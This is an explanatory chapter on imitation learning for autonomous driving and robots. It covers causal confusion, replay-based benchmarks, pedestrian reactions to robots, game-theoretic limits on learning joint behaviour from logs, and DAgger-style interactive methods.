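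The same confusion can affect what the learner does next. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly predicts that whichever box the expert opens will contain the prize. When the model has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is, it picks one at random and then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize there, although the true probability is one half.

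In the recordings, the expert knew where the prize was, so its choice of box was evidence of the prize's location, but the model's own choice gives no such evidence. At the junction, A entered only after a nod, so in the log B was always yielding when A had rolled forward a metre. Once the learner has rolled forward a metre, it therefore keeps going, because that is the best prediction of what A would do next.

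Ortega and colleagues also simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knew which arm was best and chose it 60% of the time. An imitator without that knowledge played 20 rounds, learning as it went. When it treated its own past choices as if the expert had made them, it settled on a wrong arm in two of three runs. When it learned only from the payouts, it ended up mostly on the best arm in all three. Three runs of each kind are too few to measure the difference, but the mathematics predicts it.

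Their remedy is to train the learner on situations that follow from its own actions, with the expert supplying the right action each time. DAgger does something similar to deal with unvisited states, but it would add little for that purpose if the learner could already predict the expert perfectly. When information is hidden, the learner needs the expert's answers however good its predictions are. Ortega and colleagues argue that even a dataset containing every possible sequence of events would not be enough without assumptions about what is hidden.

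How much this matters depends on how soon the learner can detect the hidden information. A learner that keeps watching can correct its mistake if B's braking makes the intention obvious half a second after the learner starts to move, but not if the first sign comes too late for the learner to stop.

### Mistaking an effect for a cause

A learner can also misidentify why the expert acted. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A learner that sees the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light. When that learner drives, it waits for the light before braking, but the light comes on only when it brakes. A learner that cannot see the dashboard has to use the pedestrian ahead to decide when to brake, and it drives well.

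They tested this in simple control tasks and video games by giving learners information about the previous action. In Pong, they showed the previous action as a number in the corner of the screen. The learner that saw the number predicted unseen demonstrations better than one that did not, but played worse.

De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game. A learner given the car's past positions predicted human driving better than one without them. However, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, though collision counts varied a lot.

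De Haan and colleagues' solution is to let the learner act. They train a network that can work with any subset of its inputs, try different subsets in the task, and keep the inputs that lead to good results. In two control tasks this took tens of episodes. Asking an expert about selected situations also worked in those two tasks, but not in the video games.

Engineers can sometimes fix the problem without letting the learner act. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) does so for learners that repeat their previous action, but its method requires knowing in advance that the previous action is the misleading variable. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each known form of causal confusion has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that any of these fixes works for another form. The general remedy, asking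 an expert while the learner acts, takes a lot of the expert's time.

In one form, a driving policy that receives its own speed can learn that a stopped car stays stopped, because in a log a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a tenth of a second later. On an empty road the car merely fails to start, but at the junction B would also have to work out how to respond to a car that isn't moving.

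### Replaying traffic that cannot react

Engineers usually want to test a learner before it meets a real B, and the easiest way is to replay the log around it. Suppose that in the log, A reached the point where the two paths cross at 3 seconds and B reached it at 4.5 seconds. A learner that takes A's place but sets off 1.5 seconds later arrives at the same moment as B. A real driver would probably have seen the learner and braked, but the replayed B keeps to its logged trajectory and hits it. The simulator therefore counts a collision that might not have happened on the road.

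Replay can also make a learner look better than it is. If the learner approaches the junction much faster than A did, the replayed B still slows down at the same moment, although a real driver might have refused to give way. A learner trained in such a simulator could not affect what B did, so it would have no reason to learn to inch forward or make its intentions clear.

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) compared ways of testing planners, the programs that choose a car's path. They used nuPlan, a simulator built on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. In an *open-loop* test, the simulator replays the whole log, including the movements of the car the planner is meant to drive, and scores how closely the planner's predictions match what the human driver did. In a *closed-loop* test, the planner drives for 15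 seconds and is scored on measures such as collisions, progress and comfort. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a set of rules for keeping a safe distance from the car in front. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, rule-based traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned, ignores other road users) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
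| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules, compares 15 possible plans) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| The human driver's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The best planner in the open-loop test, PDM-Open, receives only the centre line of its route and its own recent motion. Because it has no information about other road users, a high open-loop score cannot be evidence that a planner interacts well with them. IDM has the lowest open-loop score but drives better than all three learned planners.

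Past motion had the same effect as in the experiments on causal confusion. Adding the previous two seconds of motion to a version of PDM-Open without the centre line raised its open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered its score in replayed traffic from 50 to 34.

These results are better evidence about unvisited states than about partners' reactions. In an example from Dauner and colleagues, PDM-Open's small errors build up until it leaves the road, which could happen on an empty road. Each planner also scores about the same whether or not the other vehicles react. But neither kind of traffic represents people well. Dauner and colleagues describe the replayed vehicles as too aggressive, because they ignore the car under test, and the rule-based ones as unrealistically passive.

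In the last row of the table, the human driver's path scores 94 in replayed traffic but only 80 when rules control the other vehicles. The driver chose that path in response to what the other vehicles did at the time, so it fits less well when they do something else.

Newer benchmarks add vehicles controlled by a model trained on logs. *Driving is a Game* (2025) tests its planner in replayed, rule-based and learned traffic. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that the human driver's path scored 75.9 in rule-based traffic and 94.3 in learned traffic. The learned vehicles therefore leave room for a human driver much as the recorded ones did. But they may not react realistically to a car that drives unlike any human, because their training data contain no such car.

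The choice of simulated traffic also affects which planner scores best. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) summarises a study by Hagedorn and colleagues in which planners scored lower in learned traffic than in rule-based traffic. The drop varied between planners, and their ranking changed. The paper adds that some scoring rules measure how closely a planner follows the human driver's path. These rules penalise good driving when other vehicles react, because following that path makes less sense the more they do so.

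### Robots among pedestrians

A planner that ignores people's reactions altogether can also be too cautious. Suppose a robot wants to cross a busy hall, and a model trained on recordings without robots gives each of 20 walkers a 10% chance of getting in its way. If these chances are independent, the probability of a clear path is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the robot stays where it is. Now suppose that nine out of ten of the walkers who would have been in the way step aside for it. Each walker's chance of blocking the robot drops to 1%, and the probability of a clear path rises to 82%. (These numbers are invented too.)

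Roboticists call this the *freezing robot problem*. Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACME*, cite Trautman and Krause's 2010 work on it and warn that a robot trained to keep a fixed distance from everybody may do well among a few people but freeze in a crowd. Tang and colleagues describe the same tendency in cars that predict other drivers' paths without accounting for how the cars themselves influence those drivers. People in crowds make room for each other, as the experiment with distracted students showed. But a robot that assumes people will make room can make the opposite mistake, like the car that accelerated because its model predicted the human would always yield. To avoid both mistakes, engineers need to know how people respond to robots.

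For *PeRoI* (2025), Agrawal, Ostermann-Myrau and colleagues filmed pedestrians from above on a path between office buildings and on a university square. They recorded 15,461 walks with no robot, 2,948 with a stationary robot and 260 with a moving one. They labelled each walk near a robot by hand, according to whether the person avoided the robot, approached or turned towards it, or did neither.

| Robot | Avoided it | Approached or turned towards it | Average distance kept |
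|---|---|---|---|
| HSR, a wheeled robot with an arm, standing | 27.2% | 4.4% | 3.05 m |
| MPO700, an industrial platform, standing | 34.0% | 1.6% | 3.26 m |
| Go1, a four-legged robot, standing | 26.4% | 7.8% | 3.24 m |
| Go1, moving | 26.1% | 8.0% | 3.41 m |

About a third of the pedestrians reacted visibly, and not all in the same direction. A log of the same square without robots could not show how many people would turn towards a four-legged robot. Reactions also depended on the type of robot, as fewer people avoided the Go1 than the industrial platform.

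The labels were similar whether or not the robot moved. Agrawal and colleagues conclude from the average distances that a moving robot repels people more strongly, but the difference is 17 centimetres and comes from only 260 walks. An operator steered the moving robot along a set path, so the data show how people react to a robot passing by, but not to one that gives way or pushes ahead. The researchers also removed walks in which people lingered or circled, to concentrate on people who were going somewhere. This may have excluded some of the people most interested in the robot.

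Someone avoids a robot if they deviate from the path they would have taken without it. Nobody can film that path, so whoever labelled each walk had to judge what it would have been. The walks with no robot help by showing where people usually go, but the percentages in the table still depend on those judgements.

### What natural variation in a log can reveal

Drivers in A's position do not all behave alike, so a log contains many reactions to different ways of approaching a junction. If some drivers always approach slowly, whatever the other driver is doing, comparing how others respond to slow and fast drivers is much like running an experiment. A model trained on enough of these encounters could learn much about reactions without the learner taking part in any of them.

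In *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*, Karnan, Nair and colleagues found such differences between people steering robots around a campus in Texas. Given ten seconds of sensor readings and joystick commands, a program correctly picked which of two operators was driving in 74% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The test used only 16 trips along one route, but it suggests that people have personal styles even when they are all trying to be considerate.

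Natural variation is enough only under certain conditions. *Space as an Interventional Invariant* (2026), whose own subject is how machines can learn about space, states two that apply to logged data generally:

- *No unrecorded common cause.* Nothing missing from the log influences both the expert's choice and what happens afterwards.
- *Enough variation.* In every situation in the log, the expert sometimes takes each of the possible actions.

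The invented junction violates both, because the log omits the nod and A never goes without one. Suppose instead that A goes in 10% of the encounters without a nod. B then yields in (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2) / 0.55, or about 88%, of the encounters in which A goes. If the log still omits the nod, engineers can estimate only this combined figure, which is closer to the correct 57.5% but still far too high. If the log includes the nod, they can estimate the 0.95 and the 0.2 separately and calculate the correct figure.

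If the log includes the nod but A never goes without one, the probability that B would yield if A did could be anything from 0 to 1. Engineers can conclude only that if a learner always goes, B would yield between 47.5% and 97.5% of the time. They could plan for the worst case that fits the log by assuming 47.5%.

A bigger log helps when the informative encounters are rare but do occur. Suppose half the encounters have no nod, and A goes in one in a thousand of those. Then 10,000 encounters contain about five examples, and a million contain about 500. The extra examples help only if the log records the nod and anything else that made those encounters unusual.

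Logs are therefore most useful for learning how people react to ordinary differences in speed and timing, which are common and often unrelated to the other driver. They are much less useful for learning how people react to a car that brakes halfway across a junction for no visible reason. Human drivers seldom do that, and when they do, both drivers may be braking for an obstacle that the log omits.

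Neither condition guarantees that people will treat a machine as they treated the person in the log. Recordings of robots in public are better evidence, but people often control the robots. In Karnan and colleagues' study, the operators walked about two metres behind the robot, so pedestrians may have been reacting to both. Marpally and colleagues have since collected 29 hours of data from human-controlled robots in five countries. Recordings of machines that act on their own would avoid this problem, but they can go out of date when engineers change how the machines behave, as Waymo did when it made its cars more assertive.

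## What is proved about learning joint behaviour from logs alone

Since 2024, several groups have used game theory to work out how much a learner can lose by not knowing what to do when a partner departs from the logged behaviour. They mostly assume that the log records everything the experts could see, so their results show what remains difficult even without unrecorded cues.

### Games, equilibria and the Nash gap

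The usual model is a *Markov game*. At each step the players are in some state, and each chooses an action without knowing what the others are choosing. Each player then receives a payoff, and the state and actions determine the probability of each possible next state. The junction is a small example. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a driver gets 2 points for going first and 1 for going second. If both wait, neither gets anything, and if both go, they crash and lose 10 points each.

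A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. "A goes and B waits" is an equilibrium, and so is "B goes and A waits". "Both wait" is not, because either driver could get 2 points instead of none by going.

The *Nash gap* measures how far a set of policies is from equilibrium. Let V₁(π₁, π₂) be player 1's expected total payoff when the players use policies π₁ and π₂. By switching to the best possible policy π′, player 1 could gain

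max over π′ of V₁(π′, π₂) − V₁(π₁, π₂)

The Nash gap is the larger of this gain and player 2's corresponding gain, although some papers add the two. It is zero at an equilibrium and 2 when both drivers wait. If the policies are copies of experts, a large gap means that a player facing one of the copies can do much better by departing from the logged behaviour.

### Matching the experts' payoff is the easy part

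In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) consider a navigation app that recommends routes to many drivers and learns from the recommendations of an earlier version. If every driver obeys, the app is in effect a single learner controlling all the cars, so behaviour cloning has the same T²ε guarantee as for one learner.

Drivers can also ignore the advice. Suppose a driver who follows it scores 5 under either version. Under the old app, a driver who took a certain shortcut would have met other cars there and scored 4, so nobody took it, and the new app's training data contain no such case. If the new app happens to send the other cars elsewhere once somebody takes the shortcut, that driver scores 7. The two versions are equally good for drivers who follow the advice, but under the new one a driver can gain 2 points by ignoring it.

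The gain from deviating under the new app is the sum of three differences:

- what the deviating driver gets under the new app minus what the same driver would have got under the old one (7 − 4 = 3);
- what deviating would have gained under the old app (4 − 5 = −1);
- what an obedient driver gets under the old app minus what the same driver gets under the new one (5 − 5 = 0).

Cloning makes the last difference small but does not affect the middle one. The 3 points depend on what the old app would have recommended after a deviation that never happened. Tang and colleagues construct a game in which the learner visits each state, and takes each action there, exactly as often as the expert does, yet the incentive to deviate grows in proportion to the episode's length.

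Letting the learner practise is also not enough. A learner acting alone can try out its policy, see where its mistakes lead, and steer back to familiar states. But in a game, a partner can take the learner to an unfamiliar state and keep it there, and practice does not reveal what the expert would have done there.

### A state that the experts avoid

A game with three states is enough to show the problem. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) uses one that begins in a state we can call Start. Player 2 alone decides whether the game moves to Quiet, where nobody wins or loses anything, or to Contest, where one player wins whatever the other loses.

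The payoffs here are simpler than those in the paper. If player 2 enters Contest, player 1 chooses left or right. In one version of the game, left wins player 1 0.1 points from player 2, and right loses player 1 1 point to player 2. The other version swaps these payoffs. Expert players know which version they are playing, so player 2 would lose 0.1 points by entering Contest and always chooses Quiet instead. The two versions therefore produce identical logs, in which Contest never appears.

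Now a learner takes player 1's place. If it chooses left or right at random, player 2 gains 0.45 points on average by entering Contest in either version. If it favours one side, player 2 gains even more in the version where that side is wrong. Both results hold however many games are in the log.

Entering Contest is a good move against the learner, though it would be a mistake against the expert. Freihaut and colleagues show that a log can be insufficient even if it covers every state that a sensible opponent of the expert would visit, which earlier work had left open. The log also has to cover states that become attractive to an opponent only because the learner handles them badly. Otherwise, for any method that learns only from a log, there is a game in which the Nash gap stays at or above (T − 1)/60, with payoffs of roughly −1 to 1 per step.

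### How much data a learner needs

If the log contains some play in Contest, perhaps because engineers sometimes started the experts there, the amount needed depends on a *coverage coefficient*, C_max. For each state, we divide how often a deviating partner could make the game reach it by how often it appears in the log. The partner may choose the best response to any policy that the learner might end up with, and C_max is the largest ratio across all states and such responses. If player 2 can always force Contest but only one logged game in 100 goes there, C_max is 100, and it is infinite if no logged game does.

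Freihaut and colleagues prove that to bring the Nash gap down to about ε, a learner may need a log whose size is at least of the order of

C_max / ε²

Here ε is the gap we are willing to accept, not the copying error. For this proof, Contest is a game of matching pennies. Each player shows heads or tails, and player 1 wins if they match, with a small bonus for two heads. The best policy is to show heads a little less than half the time, and how much less depends on the bonus. With a bonus of 0.1 the expert shows heads in 48.8% of games, and with 0.2 in 47.6%. It takes several thousand observations to tell these percentages apart reliably, so if only one game in 100 reaches Contest, we need several hundred thousand games.

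Behaviour cloning is nevertheless *rate-optimal* among methods that use only a log. The amount of data that guarantees its success also grows as 1/ε², so halving the acceptable gap takes four times as much data, and no offline method can improve on that rate. But this amount grows with the square of C_max. When C_max is 100, the amount known to be enough for cloning is 100 times the amount every offline method is known to need, apart from factors for the size of the game. A better offline method might therefore need less data when coverage is poor, but every offline method needs some coverage.

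These results treat every state as unrelated to every other. If a log has no purple cars, a learner that treats "purple car approaching" as a separate state learns nothing about that state, while one that describes cars only by position and speed still has plenty of examples. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proves that a coefficient based on such descriptions can replace C_max and can be much smaller. The description must still include everything that matters for the choice of action.

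One test of this was a race between two players on a three-by-three grid, where the first to reach one corner wins. Cloning failed when the learner treated all 72 combinations of positions as unrelated, and it also failed with a hand-made description of how the states resembled each other. With a description produced by a neural network, the Nash gap fell to zero. A log that omits some states can therefore be enough, but it is hard to know in advance which description will work.

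### Asking the experts

The learner doesn't need a log with good coverage if it can ask the experts what they would do in any state it reaches. Freihaut's group had shown this a few months earlier with a method called MURMAIL (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Equilibria from Data*). While one player follows the learner's current policy, a program trains the other to seek out states where that policy differs most from the expert's. The expert says what to do there, the learner's policy moves towards the answer, and the search begins again. The number of questions in the guarantee grows as 1/ε⁸, where ε is the acceptable gap, so halving the gap multiplies that number by 256.

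The later method, MAIL-WARM, reduces this to four times as many, the best possible rate. It works as follows:

1. Player 2 follows the expert's policy. A program controls player 1 and learns by trial and error to reach each state at each step of the game, whether or not doing so pays.
2. The program then plays many games using what it has learned, and the expert's actions in them become a dataset for player 2.
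3. The players swap roles to produce a dataset for player 1.
4. Behaviour cloning learns a policy for each player from these datasets.

The copying method is the same as before, but the data are different. In the grid race, the Nash gap of ordinary cloning stopped shrinking no matter how much expert play it received. Both interactive methods kept reducing theirs, and MAIL-WARM used far fewer questions than the other. The worst-case guarantee is still demanding because it includes the cube of the number of states times the cube of the number of actions. For this small grid with four moves, that product is already about 24 million, before accounting for the length of the game or the accuracy required.

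Viano and colleagues used a similar method with neural networks to learn Connect Four, in which the starting player can always win with perfect play. Against an opponent trained to beat it, the learner won 21% of games as the starting player, while ordinary cloning won none. Against the weakest of the solver-based opponents, which played with added noise, the learner won 97% and cloning won 54%. Even a weak opponent can evidently cause trouble, because it too can reach positions that two experts would never produce.

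### When an exact copy is enough

In *Matching Multiple Experts*, Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) prove that the Nash gap is zero if the learner exactly reproduces how often the experts take each action in each state, and the experts visit every state. If the experts leave some states unvisited, then even with perfect matching the gap can again grow in proportion to the length of the game, as in the navigation app example.

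Matching how often the experts visit each state is not enough to learn their joint behaviour, even if they visit every state. Bergerault and colleagues give an example with three states and two players who always receive the same payoff, so the failure does not require a conflict of interest. The learned pair spends a third of its time in each state, just as the experts do, but loses 1 point per step while the experts gain two thirds of a point on average. The payoff depends on how the players move between states, which visit frequencies do not capture. In traffic, a model can likewise put cars in the right places at the right frequencies and still move them between those places in the wrong way.

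One kind of expert makes copying much safer. A policy is *dominant* if it is the best choice whatever the other players do. If every expert has a dominant policy, then

Nash gap ≤ 2nε / (1 − γ)²

where n is the number of players and ε is again the average copying error in the experts' states. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later payoffs count for less, so that 1/(1 − γ) acts as the horizon. With two players, a horizon of 10 and an error of 0.001, the gap is at most 0.4 out of a possible 20. The guarantee holds because a partner looking for the best response to the learner can do no better than the expert's own policy, so there is no new behaviour to prepare for.

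Braking for a fallen tree may be close to dominant, since it is right whatever the other drivers do, but whether to go first at a junction depends on the other driver. With the invented payoffs above, if B goes with probability q, A expects 2 − 12q from going and q from waiting, so A should go if q is below about 15% and wait if it is above. Bergerault and colleagues extend their guarantee to games in which the best response changes only gradually as the partner's policy changes. At the junction, the best response switches abruptly, so a small error in copying B can reverse what A ought to do.

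### Partners who are not trying to win

Most of these theorems describe the worst case. They show that there is some game in which every offline learner fails, but not that learners must fail at junctions or on pavements. The proven lower bounds on the amount of data needed are for games where one player's gain is the other's loss, whereas two drivers both want to avoid a crash. The theorems also assume that the experts play an exact equilibrium, while the drivers in a traffic log hesitate and misjudge each other. Their mistakes may even help the learner, because the log then includes states that perfect players would avoid.

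People do sometimes exploit cautious machines, though, including some of the pedestrians who played chicken with a self-driving vehicle. If a pedestrian makes a self-driving car stop at every encounter by standing in front of it, and people do this to human drivers once in 10,000 encounters, the coverage ratio for that state is 10,000. Friendly partners make unvisited states rarer and probably less harmful, but the log has no examples of these states, whether a partner reaches them out of malice, curiosity or confusion.

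The remedy is harder to transfer to real roads. MAIL-WARM needs an expert who will keep playing while a program steers towards every state it can reach, which would include crashes. It also needs answers from the experts on both sides, and although engineers can hire a driver to say what A should do, they can't ask every stranger who might be B.

*On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) models cooperative strangers more closely. The learner studies a log of a population's members interacting, then plays a repeated game with one of them. It needs the log because the members may rely on arbitrary conventions. For example, flashing the headlights could mean "after you" in one town and "I'm coming through" in another, and a newcomer with good intentions still wouldn't know which was meant.

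How much a learner needs to copy depends on how its partners respond to mistakes. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, proved that no method can reliably learn to cooperate with every possible adaptive partner, even if each partner has some fixed strategy it would cooperate with. For example, a partner may refuse to cooperate ever again after a single wrong move. The learner would then have to imitate a member of the population perfectly, and the right move may depend on everything that has happened so far. If the learner and its partner each have two actions, there are 64 possible histories after three steps and over a million after ten.

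Loftin and colleagues show that a learner needs far less data if the population meets two conditions. Each member must do nearly as well as the best single action would have done in hindsight, whoever the partner is. Any two members must also soon reach an outcome about as good as an equilibrium for which no other equilibrium is better for both. The learner can then imitate the population only until the pair has settled into a good arrangement, and afterwards commit to behaviour that gives the partner an incentive to continue. It does not have to know how a human would act on every later turn, because the partner will adapt.

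Of these results, this is the most encouraging for learning from logs, and people plausibly meet its conditions better than an opponent in matching pennies does. But the theory concerns long relationships, whereas two drivers at a junction interact for only a few seconds, and the opening phase may take up most of that time. The theory also assumes that the log records each person's preferences, and a traffic log does not include information such as who was in a hurry.

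Partners who adapt may also stop cooperating in ways that are hard to notice. Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025), in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, imagine an office assistant that keeps giving work to people who have said they cannot take it on. These people stop mentioning their constraints, and the assistant doesn't ask. If colleagues in the training data never had reason to stop mentioning theirs, the assistant has no example of how to regain people's cooperation.

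## Collecting data while the learner acts: DAgger and its successors

Logged trajectories contain no examples of how to get out of situations the experts never got into. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues published in 2011, addresses this by letting the learner act and asking the expert what to do in the situations it reaches. Most later methods of this kind build on DAgger.

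### The algorithm

Suppose engineers are training a learner to keep a car in its lane, with an experienced driver as the expert. DAgger works as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset and any policy at all.
2. For round i, choose a number βᵢ between 0 and 1. At each step of the round, the car follows the expert with probability βᵢ and the learner's current policy otherwise.
3. Drive several episodes of T steps in this way.
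4. For every situation the car reaches, record what the expert would do there, even if the learner was driving.
5. Add these pairs of situation and action to the pairs from all earlier rounds.
6. Train a new policy on the whole dataset by ordinary supervised learning, and go back to step 2.
7. After N rounds, keep the policy that does best in validation.

Engineers usually set β₁ to 1, so the expert chooses every action in the first round and the first policy is trained by behaviour cloning. In the simplest version, β is 0 from then on. It can also shrink gradually, which stops poor early policies from filling the dataset with situations that a better policy would never reach. The theory requires only that the average of the βs tends to zero as the number of rounds grows.

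Because of step 4, the dataset includes corrections for the learner's own mistakes. If the learner has drifted half a metre to the right and is steering further right, the dataset gains an example of that position labelled "steer left".

### From regret to a guarantee

Ross and colleagues analyse DAgger as a repeated game. In each round the learner commits to a policy and then receives a loss function, which gives any policy's average error in the situations that this round's policy reached. The learner's *regret* is its average loss over all rounds minus that of the best single policy in hindsight. A *no-regret* method has regret that shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. Step 6 of DAgger always chooses the policy that would have done best over all the rounds so far, which is a no-regret method if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl.

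The guarantee follows quickly. For simplicity, let the learner do all the driving:

1. Let ε be the average loss of the best single policy on everything collected in N rounds, and γ the regret.
2. By the definition of regret, the policies' average loss is ε + γ, where each policy's loss counts only the situations that it reached itself.
3. The policies cannot all be worse than their own average, so at least one has a loss of ε + γ or less in its own situations.
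4. After enough rounds, roughly in proportion to T, γ is negligible.

Unlike cloning, DAgger therefore makes the error small in the situations that the learner itself brings about.

A small error rate still has to translate into a small cost. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost of an episode if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner errs with probability ε in its own situations, then

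J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

To see why, imagine a series of episodes. In the first, the expert drives all the way. In the next, the learner drives for one step and the expert for the rest, then the learner drives for two steps, and so on until the learner does all the driving. Neighbouring episodes differ in who drives at a single step. The change at that step adds at most u times the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert. Over T steps, these additions come to at most uTε. (DAgger's own theorem adds a constant for the rounds it takes to learn.)

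Let T be 100 and ε be 0.01. If one wrong action takes the car off its line and the expert needs three steps to bring it back, each costing 1, then u is 3 and the extra cost is at most 3. The T²ε bound for cloning is 100. But if one wrong action sends the car off a cliff, every remaining step costs 1 and u can be as large as T. DAgger's bound is then also 100, because the expert's labels don't help in a state from which even the expert can't recover.

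Foster and colleagues call essentially the same quantity the recoverability parameter. They point out that even when it is small, DAgger's guarantee grows in proportion to T, and that cloning with the logarithmic loss achieves the same growth under their conditions. DAgger can therefore help most where those conditions fail, for instance when no policy in the model class matches the expert exactly. Even then, DAgger's ε may be larger than cloning's, because its policy has to fit a wider range of situations. The proof of DAgger's guarantee also does not strictly cover neural networks, whose loss is not convex in their weights.

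### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track floating in space. The kart can fall off at any point, and the game then returns it to the middle of the track. The learner set the steering five times a second from a weighted sum of the colours in a 25 by 19 pixel image. A human player supplied the correct steering, giving about 1,000 examples per lap. Cloning did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were nearly alike and taught the learner little about recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of one lap each, and never fell after 15. With SMILe, an earlier interactive method that switches at random between the policies from different rounds, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

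In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. Mario had a minute to cross stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The cloned Mario often got stuck against an obstacle, because the planner always jumped well before reaching one and its examples never included a jump from right beside it. DAgger's policies also got stuck, but they then learned to jump free from the planner's answers. Mario covered 3,030 units on average when β halved every round, and 2,980 when β was 0 after the first round. Ross and colleagues suggest that the planner's occasional moves freed Mario in the early rounds, so fewer examples showed him stuck in the same place. The difference is small, and keeping the planner in control for longer made learning much slower.

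The last test in the DAgger paper was reading handwritten words one letter at a time, where the program used its guess at each letter to help predict the next. Reading each letter separately gave 82% accuracy. Training with the true previous letter, which corresponds to cloning, gave 83.6%. DAgger gave 85.5%, because the program trained on inputs that included its own wrong guesses. A wrong guess changes only a small part of the input for the next letter, so there was less compounding error to remove.

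Mistakes did little harm in all three tests. The game returned the kart to the track after a fall, Mario could jump free when stuck, and a misread letter had little effect on the reading of the rest of the word.

### Asking the expert less often

DAgger needs the expert to give an answer for every situation the learner reaches. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) notes that for this reason the expert has usually been another program. A person would get tired of giving so many answers. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) proposes SafeDAgger, which adds a second network called a *safety policy*. This network predicts, without consulting the expert, whether the learner's steering angle will differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. If the predicted difference is small, the learner drives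 and the expert doesn't have to answer. Otherwise the expert takes over, and only these situations enter the dataset.

In a racing simulator with a rule-based program as the expert, SafeDAgger needed far fewer of the expert's answers than DAgger and completed more laps without a crash. Its safety policy compared only the learner's steering with the expert's, not their braking. That may be enough on a racetrack, but drivers at a junction give way mainly by slowing down.

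When SafeDAgger hands over control, the expert never finds out what the learner was about to do. *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) has an uncertain robot show the teacher its plan. The teacher can approve the plan, demonstrate a better one, or relabel it. For example, if a robot was told to pick up the red bolt but plans to pick up the yellow one, the teacher can relabel the plan as a good example of picking up a yellow bolt. Approved and relabelled plans join the dataset, so the teacher has less to demonstrate.

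ASkDAgger also adjusts how uncertain the robot has to be before it asks the teacher. If engineers set a sensitivity of 90%, the robot should ask in 90% of the cases where its plan would have failed. In the robot experiments, it also asked at random a fifth of the time to catch failures in plans it was confident about. On simulated table-top tasks, ASkDAgger matched or beat SafeDAgger and two other methods with far fewer demonstrations from the teacher. When a real robot learned to insert coloured bolts into a model engine, the teacher mostly just approved its plans in the later stages.

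Having a teacher approve plans suits decisions such as which bolt to pick up. Luijkx and colleagues say that it does not suit tasks that need rapid feedback. Two cars cross a junction in a few seconds, for example, which is too little time for a teacher to approve a plan. Luijkx and colleagues have also not yet studied how much of a burden teachers find the method.

### Letting the expert take over

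Even a rested and willing expert may give poor answers if the car does not respond to their steering. In the simplest version of DAgger, the expert turns a steering wheel that has no effect. With β between 0 and 1, control switches between the expert and the learner from step to step, and the steering seems to lag. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, compare this to pilots overcorrecting and causing their aircraft to oscillate. An expert who adapts to the lag is no longer showing the learner how to drive an ordinary car.

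In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the expert watches the learner drive, takes the wheel when the situation looks unsafe, steers back to safety and presses a button to return control. Only the expert's actions during these takeovers enter the dataset. Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car that had to weave between simulated stationary cars. The cloned policy left the road six times and collided once, DAgger's policy left the road once and collided once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. The test was too short for these differences to mean much statistically. In simulation, where they could run more trials, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, as the learner's share of the control grew, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the lag had made the expert's answers less reliable.

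*RoboCopilot* (2025) reports that people find it hard to say afterwards what a robot arm should have done, and lets them take over while the arm is moving. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) adds that people are bad at specifying joint commands through a remote control, and cannot do it as fast as the robot's controller runs. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out that a human expert may give different answers in the same situation, because people also act on memory.

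A long expert takeover can lead away from the situations the learner would reach by itself. Takeovers also depend on the expert stepping in early enough. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) simulated a robot arm reaching for a lever in a cluttered engine room. Cloning succeeded in 58.0% of attempts, and two rounds of HG-DAgger raised this to only 58.1%. Most failures were collisions within the first second, which left little time for a takeover.

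### Teaching recovery without letting the learner fail

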